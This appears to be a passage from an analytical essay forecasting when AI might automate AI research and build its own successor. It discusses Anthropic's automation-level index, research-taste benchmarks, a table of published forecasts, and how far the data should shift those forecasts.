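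The last row is the biggest problem for anyone trying to forecast a date. The usual formula for a logistic curve sets the upper limit at 100%, regardless of the data. If people kept closely directing 40% of the work, the curve would level off at 60% and still pass exactly through both points.

Todd and the AI Futures Project had more than two data points, because Anthropic published a chart of how the shares changed over time. The months in between help to distinguish a line from a curve, since the line gives a share of 13.5% for May and the logistic curve gives 5.6%. But they can't show where the curve levels off, because the curve with a 60% ceiling gives 6.1% for May. That is only half a percentage point higher, or about two of the index's 378 categories if all count equally.

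Later readings would be far more useful. For November 2026, the straight line predicts 39%, the curve with the 60% ceiling predicts 50%, and the ordinary logistic curve predicts 67%. A figure from Anthropic for that month could therefore rule out at least one of these forecasts.

Todd's mid-2027 date fits the ordinary logistic curve, which reaches 99% around the start of June 2027. Todd may have used that curve, but many others would give a similar date.

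### The missing data on AL5

A forecast of the AL4 share, even a perfect one, would not be a forecast of AI that builds its successor, because people would still choose every task, correct the course and approve every result if the share reached 100%. A shift to a lab that runs without people would appear at AL5, if the index captured it at all, and every published AL5 figure is zero.

The AL5 figures are all zero, so projecting them forward requires an extra assumption. One possibility is that AL5 will follow the same path as AL4 after a delay. On the logistic curve, AL4 takes 11.5 months to get from 1% to 90%. AL5 would then have to reach 1% by about mid-January 2027 to reach 90%, one reading of Todd's "near full automation", by the end of that year. If it reached 1% a year later, it would reach 90% at the end of 2028. The August figures are equally consistent with both dates.

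Moving work to AL5 depends largely on permission, so the share of work at AL5 might jump within weeks or stay at zero for years, regardless of what Claude can do.

The Superhuman AI Researcher in Lifland and colleagues' forecast doesn't match either level. A company might come to prefer AI researchers to human ones but still supervise all the AI researchers for safety, which would leave AL5 at 0%. Another company might have 90% of its work at AL5 but be unable to function without the few people who decide what the other 10% should be.

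### Why the last part may be the hardest

The categories that moved to AL4 by August were presumably the ones Claude found easiest, so the rest are harder on average. The hardest will probably include choosing which problems to work on. Extrapolations that assume the last quarter of the work will be as easy to automate as the first don't account for this difference in difficulty.

An AI working without a supervisor must also be much more reliable. Suppose building a new model takes 50 major decisions, and an uncaught mistake in any of them can ruin the result. An AI that gets each decision right 90% of the time would be very useful at AL4, where a person catches most of the errors. Without that person, it would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% reliability per decision, that rises to 61%, and at 99.9% it rises to 95%.

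Narayanan argues that people are wrong to see the chart as evidence of an approaching "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Delegating a task is different from automating it, and automating tasks is different from automating the whole research process. Even a fully automated process might not lead to faster progress, recursive self-improvement or an explosion. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before within some period, the chance of all five happening would be 17%.

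Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point. They still need engineers, they ship software only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects something similar as the AL4 share approaches 100%.

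The precedent is useful but imperfect. A lab that improves its models gets better AI researchers, an advantage a company doesn't get from writing accounting software faster. Narayanan was also writing in September, before METR estimated that the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models had roughly doubled.

Individual scientists have become more productive, but by most measures science has advanced more slowly. Narayanan also worries that AI could make this worse if everyone relies on similar models with similar ideas. A lab with 30,000 agents has far fewer than 30,000 independent points of view. If the agents all favour the same few experiments, adding more agents will achieve little.

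Chips are another obstacle, because a lab that doubles its number of agents has to divide the same compute among them.

### Why it may not be

The best reply to the argument about compute is that good judgement saves compute. The LessWrong post *Tastybench toward measuring research taste in LLM* calls research taste a "compute efficiency multiplier", because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from each chip. If AI developed better taste than people, the shortage of chips would slow it less than it slows a human team.

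AI can also be useful without the taste of the best human researcher. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's taste equals the median researcher's by September 2026 in the typical run that matches METR's estimate. AI with average taste can make up for some of its bad choices by working quickly and around the clock, at least on small experiments.

More AI might also solve the reliability problem. If a second model caught nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes, decisions that were 99% reliable would become 99.9% reliable, and the chance of getting 50 in a row right would rise from 61% to 95%. This depends on the two models making different mistakes, which isn't safe to assume when both are versions of Claude.

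Progress may also keep speeding up. Cotra points out that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The hard part could then be much harder than everything before it and still take only a few months. The automation-level extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues leaves out this effect, so it is conservative in that respect.

### Two tests of research taste

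This dispute depends heavily on whether AI can learn research taste, and two recent tests give very different impressions. The one more favorable to AI is TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. In its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model being tested designs the experiments and draws conclusions from the results. A fixed coding agent programs and runs the experiments, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer.

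Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to get the same result. Models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best human attempts in about June 2026.

The formula that Tadepalli borrows implies that software progress would be about 1.45 times as fast if all of a lab's experiments were 2.3 times as efficient. That would be a large gain, but the estimate assumes that the result on eight tasks carries over to everything else a lab does.

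TasteVal's main limitation for forecasting is that people chose the eight tasks. A model can be excellent at finding the experiment that answers a question with the fewest resources without knowing which questions are worth asking. Progress must also be measurable within a test, but the value of a research direction may not be clear for months.

The other test is closer to choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Experienced researchers had already compared the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence.

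Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with these judgements 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Someone flipping a coin for each pair would do at least that well about one time in 25, so the result is only weak evidence that Fable 5 has any such taste.

The test may still understate the abilities of the AI that Anthropic's own researchers can use, because Fable 5's restrictions on helping to build cutting-edge AI might also affect its answers about safety research. The test also treats experienced researchers' preferences as correct, so a model would lose marks for spotting a promising idea that they undervalued. In TasteVal, by contrast, a surprising choice of experiment counts as good if it works.

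The two results are compatible. Models seem to have become very good at choosing experiments once someone has set the goal, and Anthropic's next-step test supports this. The evidence that they can choose the goal is much weaker. TasteVal gives forecasters good reason to doubt that experiment selection will delay AI that builds its successor for long, but someone still has to decide what to build.

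### What the dated forecasts actually predict

Published dates for automated AI research range from 2027 to beyond 2040, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

Jack Clark of Anthropic made the best-known forecast in May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Clark gave a 30% chance that a system able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved would exist by 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that someone could tell such a system, "Make a better version of yourself", and it would do so completely autonomously.

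Clark's definition strictly limits human involvement but doesn't require a large improvement. A system that trained a slightly better version of itself would qualify, even if it was well behind the frontier. The definition also concerns what people would be able to ask a system to do, so Clark could be right even if every lab refused to let a model do it. The automation index, by contrast, measures how labs actually use their models.

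Dwarkesh Patel's unnamed contact at Anthropic gave the shortest forecast, nine months until AI beats human researchers. EconoTimes reports that Patel described the exchange on 15 October, and nine months from then would be mid-July 2027. Nobody could judge whether the forecast was right without a definition of beating human researchers.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

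Ege Erdil, a researcher in the debate Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

The most distant dates come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events.

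| Forecast | When it was made | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's contact | By October 2026 | AI beats human researchers at AI research (undefined) | Within nine months |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
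| Todd | November 2026 | Near full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI trains a more powerful successor with no human involved | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
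| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |

Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% are compatible if AI building its own successor by the end of 2028 would have a one-in-three chance of leading to an intelligence explosion by then. The milestone in the panel's question is harder to reach, because a single occupation that was hard to automate would delay it, however well AI did research.

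Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. That assumption matters a lot because Kaplan and Amodei both want to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, and gives an event an 80% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. The overall forecast is then 62% (0.7 × 80% plus 0.3 × 20%).

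### How far the index should move them

New evidence should change a forecast only to the extent that it was more likely in one future than in another. A steep rise in AL4 was fairly likely whether or not AI is about to build its own successor. Narayanan, for example, expects the AL4 share to keep rising while people remain essential.

Suppose the share had a 60% chance of rising by at least 20 points in six months if Clark's event will happen by the end of 2028, and a 45% chance if it won't. Seeing that rise should then multiply the odds of the event by 0.60 / 0.45, or about 1.33. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 67%. A forecast of 20% becomes 25%. The two assumed chances are judgements, but a much larger effect would be hard to defend because the series covers so few months, the line between AL3 and AL4 is uncertain, and there is nothing at AL5.

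That seven-point increase would be appropriate for an outsider who had adopted Clark's forecast in May and learned nothing since. Clark should probably make a smaller increase, having had access to Anthropic's internal evidence all along. The contact's forecast should stay the same, because it was already based on information from inside the company.

Erdil, Patel, Todd and the AI Futures Project all made their forecasts after Anthropic published the index, so anyone who adjusts one of those forecasts for the 26% figure is likely to count the same evidence twice.

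The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has the most reason to update because it answered months before the index appeared, but its median should still change only slightly. For example, a panel member with a median of 2050 might have given the event a 15% chance of happening by the end of 2030, mainly because of automated AI research, and spread another 35% evenly over the next twenty years. Even if the index multiplied the odds of the early date by 1.5, that chance would rise only to 21%, and the median would become about two years earlier. METR's measured acceleration and the results in mathematics are better reasons for a larger change.

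A substantial AL5 share would be much stronger evidence than anything in the September figures. A forecaster might give a share of at least 5% by mid-2027 a 50% chance if Clark is right and a 10% chance if Clark is wrong. Seeing such a share should then raise a 60% forecast that Clark is right to 88%, and seeing a lower share should reduce it to 45%. These numbers assume that a lab's AL5 share reflects what its models can do, so the forecaster would first have to find out whether the lab let any work proceed without human approval.
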